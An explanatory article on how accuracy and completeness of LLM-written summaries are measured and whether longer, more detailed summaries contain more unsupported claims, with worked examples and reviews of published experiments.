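# Do more detailed AI summaries contain more errors? Accuracy and completeness in summaries by large language models

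## What it means for a summary to be faithful and complete

Automatic summarization turns a longer text, such as a news article, a meeting transcript or a patient's record, into a shorter one that keeps the main information. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now write many of these summaries. A summary can fail either by stating something the source does not support, usually called a hallucination, or by leaving out something that matters.

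A model can avoid unsupported statements by including very little in its summaries. A single safe sentence about a forty-page report is rarely wrong, but it is also rarely useful. Comparing models by their errors therefore requires knowing how much of the source their summaries cover. A related question is whether a larger share of a summary will be wrong when a reader asks for more detail.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization*, gave 28 models the same 1,800 conversations and the same bare instruction to summarize them. Two OpenAI models, the small GPT-4o-mini and the larger GPT-5, came out almost level on accuracy: the conversations supported 96.1% of the statements in GPT-4o-mini's summaries and 96.4% of those in GPT-5's. But GPT-4o-mini's summaries contained only 49.7% of the important facts, against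 81.7% for GPT-5. On accuracy alone the two look interchangeable. (GPT-5 also managed its wider coverage without losing accuracy, so a trade-off between the two is at least not automatic.)

The model that ranks first on accuracy can rank last once completeness also counts. In *Precision Is Not Faithfulness*, Santillana (2026) asked six models to explain Formula 1 race strategy from timing data. This is not quite summarization, but a program can derive from the data every fact that a good explanation should mention. In Portuguese, xAI's grok-4.3 had the highest share of supported statements, 0.89, but mentioned only 0.46 of the relevant facts, which put it last on a score that combines the two. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest share of supported statements, 0.82, but came first on the combined score. It made 11.7 statements per explanation, compared with 4.3 for grok-4.3. The effect was much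 weaker in English, where grok-4.3 covered 0.84 of the facts and had the best combined score, so the model is not always terse.

### Faithfulness, completeness and conciseness

For years researchers scored a summary mainly by its word overlap with one that a person had written. ROUGE, the best-known measure of this kind, can give a high score to a summary that gets the facts wrong. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) gives an example. A BBC article reported that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London. One system's summary said that "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith" had won the mayoralty itself. The name, the party and the event are all wrong, but the summary still did well on ROUGE because so many of the words matched.

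Later, it became common to have a person or a language model rate each summary from 1 to 5, but such a rating doesn't show what was wrong with the summary or where. *FineSurE* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2024) proposed three percentages instead, and many later papers use its definitions. A summary is *faithful* if it neither distorts the information in its source nor adds anything a reader couldn't infer directly from it. It is *complete* if it includes all the key facts, where a key fact is a short sentence that states one important piece of information about at most two or three entities. It is *concise* if it leaves out everything else. The paper also ranks models, but the rankings are out of date because they cover GPT-4 and its contemporaries.

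Completeness and conciseness are both measured by matching the summary against the list of key facts. *Learning to Control Summaries with Score Ranking* (2026) points out that this matching does not test whether the summary is consistent with its source, so faithfulness needs a separate check.

### Faithful is not the same as true

A summary is faithful if its source supports what it says, and factual if what it says is true. A detail can be factual without being faithful. For example, a fine-tuned GPT model wrote "2016 London mayoral election" in its summary of the BBC article about Goldsmith, as did the journalist who wrote the human summary. The year is correct, but it is unfaithful because the article does not mention it and a reader could not work it out from the text.

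A statement in a summary can be true and still contradict the source. *FaithBench* (2024) gives the example of a passage that says water has a smell. A summary that describes water as odorless is factually correct but unfaithful to that passage. By the same logic, a summary that repeats the passage's mistake is faithful, even though it is false.

Maynez and colleagues call an error *intrinsic* if the model garbles material from the source, and *extrinsic* if it adds material from elsewhere. Only some extrinsic additions are harmful. Maynez and colleagues favored tolerating the true ones, though researchers had not agreed on this in 2020. Doing so would have excused few additions at the time, since over 90% of the extrinsic additions their annotators found were false.

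It now matters more whether a summary is checked against its source alone or also against outside knowledge. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human summaries with those of five recent models. On one dataset, of science news, the human summaries scored below the models' average when checkers could use only the source document, but their scores recovered when checkers could also consult outside knowledge. The human writers had more often deliberately added true context, which a source-only check counts as hallucination. Longer summaries have more room for such background, so some of what a source-only check flags in them may also be true.

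*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) treats support as always relative to a named body of evidence, which is one way to distinguish faithfulness from factuality. The score is calculated the same way in both cases, but it measures faithfulness when the evidence is the source document and factuality when the evidence is Wikipedia or a web search.

### From a summary to two percentages

The unit counted is the claim, a short statement that carries one piece of information. Min and colleagues call this an atomic fact and argue that a sentence is too coarse a unit. Sentences in the biographies ChatGPT wrote held 4.4 pieces of information on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. Song and colleagues scored faithfulness as the share of sentences without an error, but Zhou and colleagues and many others now count claims. The usual procedure has four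 steps.

1. A language model splits the summary into claims, each of which should make sense alone. Zhou and colleagues obtained about 1.1 million claims from 50,400 summaries in this way. Three other models then checked that each claim really came from its summary, and the researchers threw out the 0.22% that failed, so as not to blame a summary for a mistake in the splitting.
2. A judge, meaning a language model or a trained classifier, compares each claim with the source and decides whether the source supports it. Some judges also separate claims that the source contradicts from claims that it does not contain.
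3. Somebody lists the key facts in the source. Song and colleagues think people do this best, because they know what matters in their own field, but it is slow work, and the common compromise is for a model to draft the list and for people to correct it.
4. A judge goes down the list and decides, for each key fact, whether a reader could get it from the summary.

The first two steps give precision, which is the usual measure of faithfulness:

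$$\text{Precision} = \frac{\text{claims in the summary that the source supports}}{\text{all claims in the summary}}$$

The last two give completeness, also known as recall or coverage:

$$\text{Completeness} = \frac{\text{key facts that the summary includes}}{\text{all key facts in the source}}$$

The denominator of precision is the number of claims in the summary, which varies with how much the model writes, whereas the denominator of completeness is the length of a fixed list of key facts. Leaving out claims can therefore raise precision but never completeness. Min and colleagues acknowledge that a model that writes fewer facts may score higher on their measure.

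The list of key facts is also the part of the procedure that depends most on judgment. *SAUCE* (2026), a tool for scoring summaries of conversations, prompts a language model for only the most important facts, because asking for all of them often yields over 100 from a ten-minute recording. It repeats the prompt five times and pools the answers, since the model does not pick the same facts each time. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *UniSumEval*, had GPT-4-turbo draft the lists and three other models prune them, to an average of 8 candidates for short texts and 14 for long ones. Human annotators then struck out 164 of the 2,673 that remained. Zhou and colleagues ended with about 15 key facts per conversation. Where their drafting model had given inconsistent answers about a fact, researchers decided, and their agreement reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.60 (0 is the level expected by chance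 and 1 is perfect agreement). That is respectable, but another team could still draw up a somewhat different list and get a somewhat different score.

Both formulas also treat every item as equally important. A wrong date of birth and a wrong diagnosis each cost one claim.

### A worked example

Take a short, invented news item:

> Harwick town council voted on Tuesday to close the Mill Street bridge. Engineers had found cracks in two of its supports. The closure will start on 3 March and last eleven weeks. The repairs will cost £1.4 million, and buses will use Station Road in the meantime. The bridge has been green since 1962.

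Suppose that an editor lists six key facts: the vote to close the bridge, the cracks in two supports, the start on 3 March, the length of eleven weeks, the cost of £1.4 million, and the bus route. The green paint is not on the list. A model then writes:

> Harwick council has voted to close the Mill Street bridge, which has been green since 1962, after engineers found cracks in two of its supports. The closure starts on 3 March and will last eight weeks.

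| Claim in the summary | Does the source support it? | Key fact covered |
|---|---|---|
| The council voted to close the bridge | Yes | The vote |
| The bridge has been green since 1962 | Yes | None |
| Engineers found cracks in two supports | Yes | The cracks |
| The closure starts on 3 March | Yes | The start date |
| The closure will last eight weeks | No | None |

The source supports four of the five claims, so precision is 80%. The summary covers three of the six key facts, so completeness is 50%. The wrong duration counts twice, once as an unsupported claim and once as a missing key fact.

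Many published results use a cruder measure, the summary-level error rate, which is the share of summaries with at least one unsupported claim. By this measure, this summary counts as one failure. If it had made ten claims, eight of them supported, its precision would still be 80% and it would still count as one failure, even though it would contain two false statements. The more claims a summary makes, the more chances it has to fail on this measure, even if precision stays the same. Song and colleagues score summaries by sentence instead. One of this summary's two sentences is free of error, so its faithfulness is 50%. Its conciseness, which they define as the share of sentences that match a key fact, is 100%, because the green paint is mentioned in the same sentence as two things that matter.

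Now suppose the model had stopped after "Harwick council has voted to close the Mill Street bridge". Precision would be 100%, the summary-level count would record no failure, and completeness would be 17%. This version would score better than the longer one on every measure of accuracy, but it would be less useful to somebody who needs to catch a bus.

### Four things that "detailed" can mean

People call a summary detailed because it has more words, makes more claims, makes more specific claims, or makes more claims per word. These properties often increase together, but they don't have to.

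A longer text can contain fewer claims. In the biographies that Min and colleagues collected, ChatGPT's averaged 154.5 words and 34.7 claims, while those from PerplexityAI, which pairs a language model with a search engine, averaged 151.0 words and 40.8 claims. That is about 22 claims per hundred words for ChatGPT and 27 for PerplexityAI. Which system's biographies were more detailed therefore depends on whether detail is measured in words or claims. PerplexityAI also had higher precision, but it could search the web, so this is not evidence that dense writing is more accurate.

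A summary can become more or less specific without changing its number of claims. If the Harwick summary had "several weeks" in place of "eight weeks", it would still make five claims, but all five would be supported, and precision would rise from 80% to 100%. A strict judge still wouldn't credit it with the key fact about eleven weeks, so completeness would remain at 50%. Vague claims are harder to get wrong, and neither formula accounts for how specific a claim is.

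Researchers sometimes call specificity "granularity". Confusingly, they also use that word for how finely they split a text into claims. A finer split changes the score without changing the summary. For example, a judge could split "cracks in two of its supports" into two claims, that the supports had cracks and that two supports were cracked. The Harwick summary would then make six claims, five of them supported, and its precision would be 83%.

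Studies of detail vary different aspects of it. Some set a word limit. In Chain of Density, a prompting method that Liu and colleagues describe, GPT-4 rewrites the same summary several times, fitting in more named people, places and things without making it longer. In *Beyond Precision*, Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026) count claims and divide them by the number of reference facts that a good answer should contain. They check long answers to questions against outside evidence, so they measure factuality. On one set of questions, GPT-4o-mini made 5.2 claims per reference fact and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made 8.1. Gemini covered 44.4% of the reference facts, against 42.6% for GPT-4o-mini, but its precision was 28.6% against 38.6%. Because these are two different models, the gap in precision may have causes other than the extra claims.

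Models also don't always give more detail when asked for it. When Santillana told five of the models to state every fact the data supported, the average share of relevant facts they covered fell from 0.60 to 0.47. Raising the word limit doesn't guarantee more detail either. A model given 200 words instead of 50 can use the extra words for new claims, more precise versions of the old ones, or padding. Unless experimenters count claims as well as words, a change in the error rate could come from any of these.

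## What probability predicts when a summary gets longer

Simple probability gives a first estimate of how fast the summary-level error rate rises with the number of claims. Suppose that every claim has the same probability *p* of being unsupported and that errors are independent, so that one wrong claim makes another neither more nor less likely. The source then supports any one claim with probability 1 − *p* and all *n* claims with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one error is what remains:

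$$P(\text{at least one unsupported claim}) = 1-(1-p)^n$$

If *p* is 2%, a summary of ten claims has an 18% chance of containing an error, and a summary of forty claims has a 55% chance. The longer summary is about three times as likely to contain an error, even though expected precision is 98% for both. Clinical studies differ in whether they report the summary-level error rate or precision, so their headline rates are hard to compare. For a forty-claim summary to have only an 18% chance of containing an error, the error rate per claim would have to fall from 2% to about 0.5%.

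### When errors cluster

Errors often aren't independent. If a model confuses two patients in a set of notes, several claims will be wrong together. Some sources are also harder to summarize than others, so a few summaries contain most of the errors. The table gives the chance of at least one error in a summary under three patterns of error. In all three, 2% of claims are wrong overall, so expected precision is 98%.

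| Pattern of errors | 10 claims | 40 claims |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 18% | 55% |
| In blocks of five claims that are all right or all wrong | 4% | 15% |
| One source in ten is hard and gives 20% wrong claims; the others give none | 9% | 10% |

In the last row, a summary four times as long is hardly more likely to contain an error, because most ten-claim summaries of the hard sources already contain one. So if the share of summaries with an error stays flat as summaries get longer, that is weak evidence that the added claims are accurate.

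The AI researcher Yann LeCun used the same formula in 2023 to argue that language models cannot stay correct over long outputs. He applied it to tokens, the words and word fragments that a model produces one at a time. If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, a text of 100 tokens is entirely correct only 37% of the time. In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) reply that only about 9% of tokens depend on distant context, and that errors arise mainly in those tokens. If nine of the 100 tokens have a 1% chance of being wrong and the rest have none, the text is entirely correct 91% of the time. They also argue that errors cluster, since later text tends to stay consistent with an earlier mistake. Their paper combines results from other studies, and nobody has yet measured its error rates together on one benchmark.

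Some direct evidence suggests that errors bunch together only slightly. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write biographies from memory and checked each claim against Wikipedia and web searches. The correlation between errors in neighboring claims was only about 0.1, and close to zero for claims further apart. The researchers also falsified the opening sentence, for example by changing a date of birth, and had the model continue. Precision in the rest of the biography was 91.2%, compared with 90.8% after the original opening.

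That makes long chains of error look unlikely in this setting, but little else in a biography depends on the exact date of birth. A mistake about which person the text describes could lead to more errors. The correlation is also measured relative to each biography's own average, so it can't show whether some biographies are much less accurate than others, which is the pattern in the last row of the table.

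### The average and the added claims

So far every claim has had the same average risk, and length has left precision alone. For precision to fall, the added claims must be worse than the ones already there. If a summary has *n* claims with precision *P*, and the model adds *m* claims with precision *q*, the new precision is

$$P_{\text{new}} = \frac{nP + mq}{n+m}$$

Adding claims lowers a summary's precision, *P*, only when the precision of the added claims, *q*, is lower than *P*. If a summary has ten claims at 98% and gains ten more at 90%, its precision drops to 94%, and the reader gains, on average, nine supported claims and one unsupported one. The addition is worthwhile unless an unsupported claim does more than nine times as much harm as a supported claim does good, as it might in a medical record. If errors are independent, the chance that the summary contains at least one rises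 from 18% to 72%.

The precision of added text can be estimated from published averages. In the biographies that Zhao and colleagues collected, precision was about 94.5% at 100 words, 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. If the number of claims grows in proportion to the number of words, and longer biographies keep the claims of shorter ones, then precision was about 90% in the second hundred words and 89% in the next three hundred. On these assumptions, precision hardly changed after the first hundred words, and the average kept falling because the more accurate opening made up a smaller share of the text.

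That calculation assumes that longer texts contain the shorter ones, which is roughly true of summaries. In *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models*, Trienes, Schlötterer and colleagues (2025) had 13 models summarize the same documents in 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 words, and found that longer summaries largely expanded on shorter ones. In summaries of clinical trials, the study's topic and the condition treated appeared even at 10 words, while the study design and the statistical significance of the results mostly appeared only at 100 words or more.

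### Why added claims might be worse, and why a source might help

Zhao and colleagues suggest that a model uses its most reliable facts first and turns to less reliable ones when it has to write more. Their experiments favored this explanation over the alternatives they tried. The order found by Trienes and colleagues could have a similar effect in summaries. A news article may mention its main event in the headline and again in several paragraphs, but give the length of a road closure only once, next to three other numbers. Minor details are also easier to confuse, because the source contains more details like them. But important facts are not always easy to get right. The main result of a trial may be a hazard ratio that is easy to garble, while the city where the trial took place is unimportant but easy to copy.

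A model can run out of facts when it writes a biography from memory, but a supplied source gives it the details, so there is less reason to expect the tenth fact to be more likely to be wrong than the first. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) includes a small test of this. Models answered questions about supplied research papers on microbes and cancer, and the researchers checked every detail that was not in the experts' answers. The papers supported all 51 of these extra details from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 62 of the 64 from Gemini 2.5 Flash.

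These were answers to set questions, which direct a model to a particular part of the paper more than a request for a summary does. The sample is also small, and 51 out of 51 is still compatible with a true error rate of nearly 6%. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that extra detail is unreliable in itself.

A model can also run out of source material. To write 500 words about a 300-word article, it has to add padding, inference or outside knowledge, so it is partly back to writing from memory.

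### Errors that come from shortening

A summary can also be wrong because it is too short. Suppose a drug trial "reduced deaths in men over 60" and had no effect on anybody else. A model limited to a few words writes that the drug "reduced deaths". The source does not support this summary's only claim, because a reader would take it to include women and younger men, so precision is 0%. Restoring the words "in men over 60" raises precision to 100% without adding a claim. A longer version could add that the drug had no effect on other patients, which would make two claims, both supported.

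In the Harwick example, replacing "eight weeks" with "several weeks" made a claim safer. Here, less detail makes the claim riskier. The difference is in what the missing words were doing. If the council voted on Tuesday to close the bridge, then the council voted to close the bridge, so the day can go. But a fall in deaths among men over 60 does not imply a fall in deaths generally. Leaving out a limit on a finding turns it into a bigger finding. (A lenient judge might still pass "reduced deaths", on the ground that deaths did fall in some group.)

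Merging sentences can also create errors. A model summarizing the Harwick article could write that engineers found the cracks on Tuesday, when the vote was on Tuesday. In *Analyzing Sentence Fusion in Abstractive Summarization*, Lebanoff, Muchovej and colleagues (2019) asked people to check summary sentences that five systems had built from two sentences of a news article. The people checking judged 38.3% of the summary sentences unfaithful. When a system had joined similar-sized pieces of the two sentences, 83% were faithful, but when it had replaced a name or description in one sentence with one from the other, only 53% were. Those systems predate modern LLMs, so the rates are only of historical interest, but any writer who combines two facts in one sentence runs the same risk.

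The largest study of dropped limits is by Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*. They collected 4,900 summaries from 10 models, 4,300 of them based on abstracts from leading science and medical journals and 600 on full medical articles. Two experts coded whether each original and each summary drew a broad conclusion. Peters and Chin-Yee counted a conclusion as broad if it did any of three things:

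- It spoke of a whole category without a quantity, as in "parental warmth is protective".
- It put a result in the present tense, where the past tense would tie it to the people studied.
- It recommended an action.

An overgeneralization is a summary with a broad conclusion where the original had none. For example, one abstract reported that the diabetes drug dulaglutide, at two stated weekly doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people. LLaMA 3.3 70B left out the doses, the comparison and the time limit, and called the drug an effective and safe treatment option for them.

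Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 had a broad conclusion. The table shows how many summaries of the same abstracts had one, first after a plain request and then after a request not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Model | Plain request | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

Instructing the models to be accurate made the results worse for every model here except Claude. Newer models have replaced all of these, so the ranking now has little practical use. The figures also count changes as small as "was associated" to "is associated", which many judges would probably accept, so they aren't rates of unsupported claims in the usual sense.

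A text can be shortened without broadening its conclusions. Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the full articles with summaries from NEJM Journal Watch, which medical experts write for other experts, and these were not significantly more likely than the articles to draw broad conclusions. The odds of a broad conclusion were almost five times as high for the LLM summaries as for the experts' summaries. Heavier compression may do more harm. Compared with the originals, ChatGPT-4o's odds of a broad conclusion were about 9 times as high when it summarized abstracts and about 24 times as high when it summarized full articles. But the texts and prompts differed, and the margins of error are wide. Peters and Chin-Yee did not vary the length of the summaries, so their study can't show whether longer ones would have drawn fewer broad conclusions.

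If a model summarizes only the abstract, some of the paper's caution may already be missing. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) found that, in some fields, one LLM usually interpreted a paper's main result as stronger when it read the abstract than when it read the discussion section. *Generics in science communication* (2026) warns that LLMs may also interpret scientific statements without quantifiers, such as "some" or "most", more broadly than the scientists meant them. If so, an LLM judging a summary could miss an overgeneralization for the same reason that the LLM writing the summary made it.

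A summary that drops context can mislead a reader even when every remaining claim is supported. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, had GPT-5.4-mini compress sections of 300 company filings to about 4% of their length. Two other models read the original and compressed versions and judged whether the company's prospects were good, neutral or bad. Their judgments differed between the two versions in 31.5% of cases, compared with 7.0% when they read the original again. Caveats, comparisons and other context made up 25% of the facts in the filings but only 9% of those in the compressed versions.

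When the researchers restored missing context, 37% of the changed judgments reversed. Restoring the same number of other omitted facts reversed only 16–19%, so the extra length alone doesn't explain the recovery. Asking the model to keep qualifiers within the same length limit cut the rate of changed judgments from 31.5% to 21.2%. In a smaller test, raising the limit from 5 to 40 bullet points reduced the drift in judgments, but they still changed well above the rereading rate. The readers in these tests were models, and human analysts might be quicker to notice a missing caveat. This damage wouldn't lower a summary's precision score if the remaining claims were accurate, and it would lower the completeness score only if the list of key facts included the caveats.

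### One model at several lengths, and several models at one length

These mechanisms all apply to one model's summaries as they get longer. Comparing models is different, because a better model can be both more accurate and more complete. The table gives invented averages for two models that summarize the same sources, each with 40 key facts.

| Model and length | Claims | Supported claims | Precision | Key facts covered | Completeness |
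|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, short | 20 | 19 | 95% | 12 | 30% |
| A, long | 40 | 36 | 90% | 20 | 50% |
| B, short | 20 | 19.8 | 99% | 16 | 40% |
| B, long | 40 | 38.8 | 97% | 30 | 75% |

Both models lose precision when they write longer summaries, but a benchmark that gives each model one plain instruction could hide or exaggerate that loss. If A happens to write short summaries and B long ones, A scores 95% on precision and 30% on completeness, while B scores 97% and 75%. Somebody might conclude that adding detail doesn't reduce precision. If A instead writes long summaries and B short ones, A scores 90% and 50%, while B scores 99% and 40%. Detail would then seem to lower precision by nine points, though neither model loses more than five.

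The comparison between GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 by Zhou and colleagues has this form, so it doesn't show what would happen to GPT-5's precision if a user asked it for twice the detail. Holding length constant helps separate the two questions. At 200 words, GPT-4o's summaries of clinical trials contained 81% of the information that Trienes and colleagues looked for and Llama 3.1's contained 71%, so length doesn't explain the gap in coverage.

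A change of method can also, in principle, raise a model's whole curve. In *Decoupling Generation and Selection for Budget-Constrained Faithful Summarization*, Wang, Wang and Xu (2026) generated several drafts, split them into sentences, and picked a fixed number that scored well for support and relevance without repeating one another. With Llama 3 8B on sets of news articles, one automatic support score rose from 60 to 83. But the selected summaries overlapped less with the human-written ones, and the researchers did not count key facts, so some of the gain may have come from covering less. They also acknowledge that selecting sentences by automatic support scores may inflate results on similar scores. On single news articles, human raters found the selected summaries both more consistent with the source and more relevant, which is some evidence of a real improvement.

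### Predictions for experiments on length

The explanations lead to different predictions for a single model that summarizes the same sources at several lengths.

- If every claim carries the same risk, precision stays flat and the summary-level error rate climbs. How far that rate falls short of 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ is a measure of how much the errors cluster.
- If the safest facts go first, precision falls, and the extra errors are in claims that only the longer versions make. The fall should be smaller with a source than from memory, and it should steepen when the requested length approaches what the source can supply.
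- If the position of a claim matters in its own right, the end of a summary will be its least accurate part even when the summary is short. *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* (2025) reports that faithfulness was often lowest in the last fifth of summaries by Llama 3.1 8B. Minor details may also tend to come last, so an experiment would have to move them to tell the two explanations apart.
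- If shortening causes errors, precision rises as very short summaries get longer, and overbroad claims become rarer.

More than one of these can hold at once. Precision might rise between 10 and 50 words, as qualifiers return, and fall between 100 and 500, as minor details come in. An experiment that tested only 100 and 500 words would then find only the decline. One that tested only 10 and 500 words might find no change in precision, even though the errors at 10 words were mostly overgeneralizations and those at 500 were mostly wrong details.

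## Experiments that change only the requested length

The cleanest way to test whether more detailed summaries contain more errors is to have one model summarize the same source several times, changing only the requested word count. Few experiments do exactly this. Some request longer summaries for longer sources, one compares a word limit with no limit, and the most careful one gives the model no source.

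Even a well-designed experiment controls only the length requested, not the length of the summary the model writes. *LongWeave* (2025), a benchmark for long texts, found that most models missed the requested length, and by more when the target was longer. GPT-4o consistently wrote much less than requested. An experiment that requests ten times as many words may therefore get a text only three times as long, and length may then seem to matter less than it does.

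### The same article at two lengths

In *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, Yang, Yoon and colleagues gave six models Wikipedia texts of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens (8,000 tokens is about 6,000 English words). They asked for a standard summary of 100 to 200 words and a long one of up to 30% of the source's length. The requested length of the long summary ranged from 200 to 250 words for the shortest texts to 1,600 to 2,000 words for the longest.

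The models didn't keep to these limits. Given 7,000-token texts, GPT-4o mini wrote 172 words on average for the standard summary and 925 for the long one. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, wrote 279 and 834, although the long prompt set a minimum of 1,400. Long summaries often repeated sentences or whole paragraphs. The researchers excluded those summaries, so their results cover only the long summaries that turned out reasonably well.

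A language model split each sentence of a summary into claims. A small trained classifier called MiniCheck then scored each claim between 0 and 1 against each part of the source, and the claim kept its highest score. The result is an average of these scores, which differs from precision because correct claims rarely reach 1. For example, the correct statement that the tennis player Sara Sorribes Tormo was born on October 8 scored 0.87. An average of 0.84 therefore doesn't mean that 16% of the claims are wrong, but a drop in the average from one length to another still suggests weaker support from the source.

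The table gives averages of the published scores over the eight source lengths, multiplied by 100. Only Llama 3.1 8B summarized documents other than Wikipedia articles.

| Model and type of source | Standard summary | Long summary |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, Wikipedia | 85 | 80 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, Wikipedia | 85 | 81 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Wikipedia | 84 | 79 |
| Gemma 3 4B, Wikipedia | 86 | 83 |
| Gemma 3 12B, Wikipedia (sources up to 7,000 tokens) | 84 | 83 |
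| Qwen 2.5 7B, Wikipedia | 86 | 83 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, scientific preprints | 80 | 76 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, biomedical papers | 89 | 86 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, government reports | 90 | 90 |

On Wikipedia articles, all six models scored one to five points lower when they wrote longer summaries. The consistent drop across models is more convincing than any single model's result. On government reports, length made no difference to the scores.

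The individual figures are noisy. If length itself lowered the score, the gap between long and standard summaries should widen as the difference in requested length grows, but for Llama 3.1 8B it didn't. Its long summaries scored four points below its standard ones for 1,000-token articles, where the requested length was only slightly greater, and one point below for 8,000-token articles, where it was roughly ten times as great. In a later test of ways to reduce errors, its long summaries of 7,000-token articles averaged 72, compared with 82 in the main test. The two samples may have differed, but that 10-point gap is twice as large as any effect of length in the table.

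Yang and colleagues also scored four of the models with Song and colleagues' FineSurE method, in which GPT-4 checks each sentence for errors. They call the results error rates, but some are above 1, so they appear to be average counts of faulty sentences in each part of a summary. Adding the counts for all the parts and dividing by the average summary length gives a second estimate for the 7,000-token articles.

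| Model | Average words | Errors per summary | Errors per 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, standard | 172 | 0.25 | 1.5 |
| GPT-4o mini, long | 925 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, standard | 153 | 0.4 | 2.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, long | 751 | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, standard | 279 | 1.5 | 5.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, long | 834 | 5.3 | 6.4 |

Errors per thousand words rose in all three models, most steeply in GPT-4o mini. These counts come from few summaries, apparently fewer than 30 in each row. GPT-4o mini's standard summaries seem to have contained about five errors in total, so a few more there would remove most of the difference. Still, the long summaries scored somewhat worse with both GPT-4 and MiniCheck, which work in quite different ways.

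A second experiment used three lengths and many human raters. In *LCFO*, Costa-jussà, Andrews and colleagues (2024) collected 252 documents of about 5,000 words each, including court opinions, short stories, television scripts and news. Professional writers and three models summarized each document at 5%, 10% and 20% of its length, or very roughly 250, 500 and 1,000 words. Three annotators who had read the document rated each summary for overall quality from 0 to 10.

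| Writer | 5% of source | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 6.61 | 7.44 | 7.78 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.25 | 7.50 | 7.52 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6.27 | 6.42 | 6.32 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.32 | 6.63 | 6.60 |

Human writers did clearly better when they could write longer summaries, whereas the models' ratings barely changed. These ratings are weak evidence about errors because they measure overall quality, which also includes coverage, concision and readability. A longer summary's rating could stay the same if better coverage offset lower accuracy.

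Costa-jussà and colleagues also report an automatic score for attribution, meaning how far the source supports the summary. Between the shortest and the longest summaries, it fell from 63.5 to 61.6 for GPT-4o-mini, from 62.2 to 59.6 for Llama 3.1 70B, and from 61.8 to 59.4 for Llama 3.1 8B. The human writers' score rose with length, from 61.5 to 64.4 to 66.1. The paper's overall table lists these three human averages in the wrong order, as its tables for the separate datasets make clear. Since the score doesn't automatically fall as a text gets longer, the models' small decline may be real. But the score's correlation with human ratings of attribution was about 0.6, so a two-point change could easily mean nothing.

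### Longer summaries of longer sources

One set of results from Yang and colleagues seems to contradict all this. They measured the share of error-free sentences in Llama 3.1 8B's long summaries as the sources grew from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens and the requested length grew about eightfold. The share was 83.3% for the 1,000-token sources and 86.8% for the 8,000-token sources, and it ranged from 78.9% to 86.7% in between without any trend.

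The source had also grown eightfold. An 8,000-token article has many more simple, checkable facts than a 1,000-token one, so a model can write 1,000 words about it without padding or guessing. If the risk of error depends on the share of the source a summary tries to use, summaries that use a constant 30% should have a roughly constant error rate. The result fits that idea and counts against the simpler one that every extra hundred words makes a summary less accurate, regardless of the source.

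The result isn't a clean test of either, though. Since Llama fell well short of the longest targets, its summaries of long articles probably took up less than 30% of the source, which would have made the task easier. The articles also differed between source lengths. And longer sources bring other problems, such as more names to confuse, which could offset any advantage. The result does rule out, for this model, a steep decline that depends on word count alone.

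Asking for a 1,000-word summary of a long report instead of a 200-word one resembles a request for more detail, because the model must cover a larger share of the source. That share doesn't change when a user asks for 1,000 words about a long report and 200 words about a short one, so the extra length there isn't like a request for more detail.

### Why the end of a summary is often its weakest part

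*Hallucinate at the Last* examines where errors fall inside a summary. Yang and colleagues first had GPT-4o mini summarize 6,000-token Wikipedia texts in about 50, 200 and 800 words. In the 800-word summaries, support for the claims fell markedly toward the end. To study this across models, they divided every summary into five equal parts, averaged the claim scores in each, and subtracted the last part's score from the average of the other four. A positive number means the ending is less well supported than the rest.

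The next table gives that shortfall in points, again averaged over the source lengths.

| Model and type of source | Standard summary | Long summary |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, Wikipedia | 4.3 | 4.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, Wikipedia | 4.7 | 5.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Wikipedia | 3.7 | 5.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B, Wikipedia | 7.5 | 4.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B, Wikipedia (sources up to 7,000 tokens) | 6.0 | 4.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Wikipedia | −1.0 | −0.2 |
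| Llama 3.1 8B, scientific preprints | 1.6 | 4.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, biomedical papers | 0.0 | 4.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, government reports | 1.7 | 2.9 |

Every model except Qwen did worse in the last fifth of its summaries. The paper describes this drop as more severe in long summaries, which is true of Llama 3.1 8B, most clearly on biomedical papers. But on Wikipedia articles, GPT-4o mini's drop hardly changed with length, and the two Gemma models' drops shrank as summaries got longer. Even 150-word summaries could have a weak last fifth, which is hard to blame on length.

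On Wikipedia articles, the first fifth of a long summary also scored lower than the first fifth of a standard one in all six models, so the ending does not explain why the long summaries scored lower overall. For Llama 3.1 70B, the score for that first fifth fell from 90 to 83. The first fifth of a 150-word summary is about a sentence, typically saying who somebody is and when they were born. The first fifth of a 900-word summary covers much more, so it may score lower because it includes harder material.

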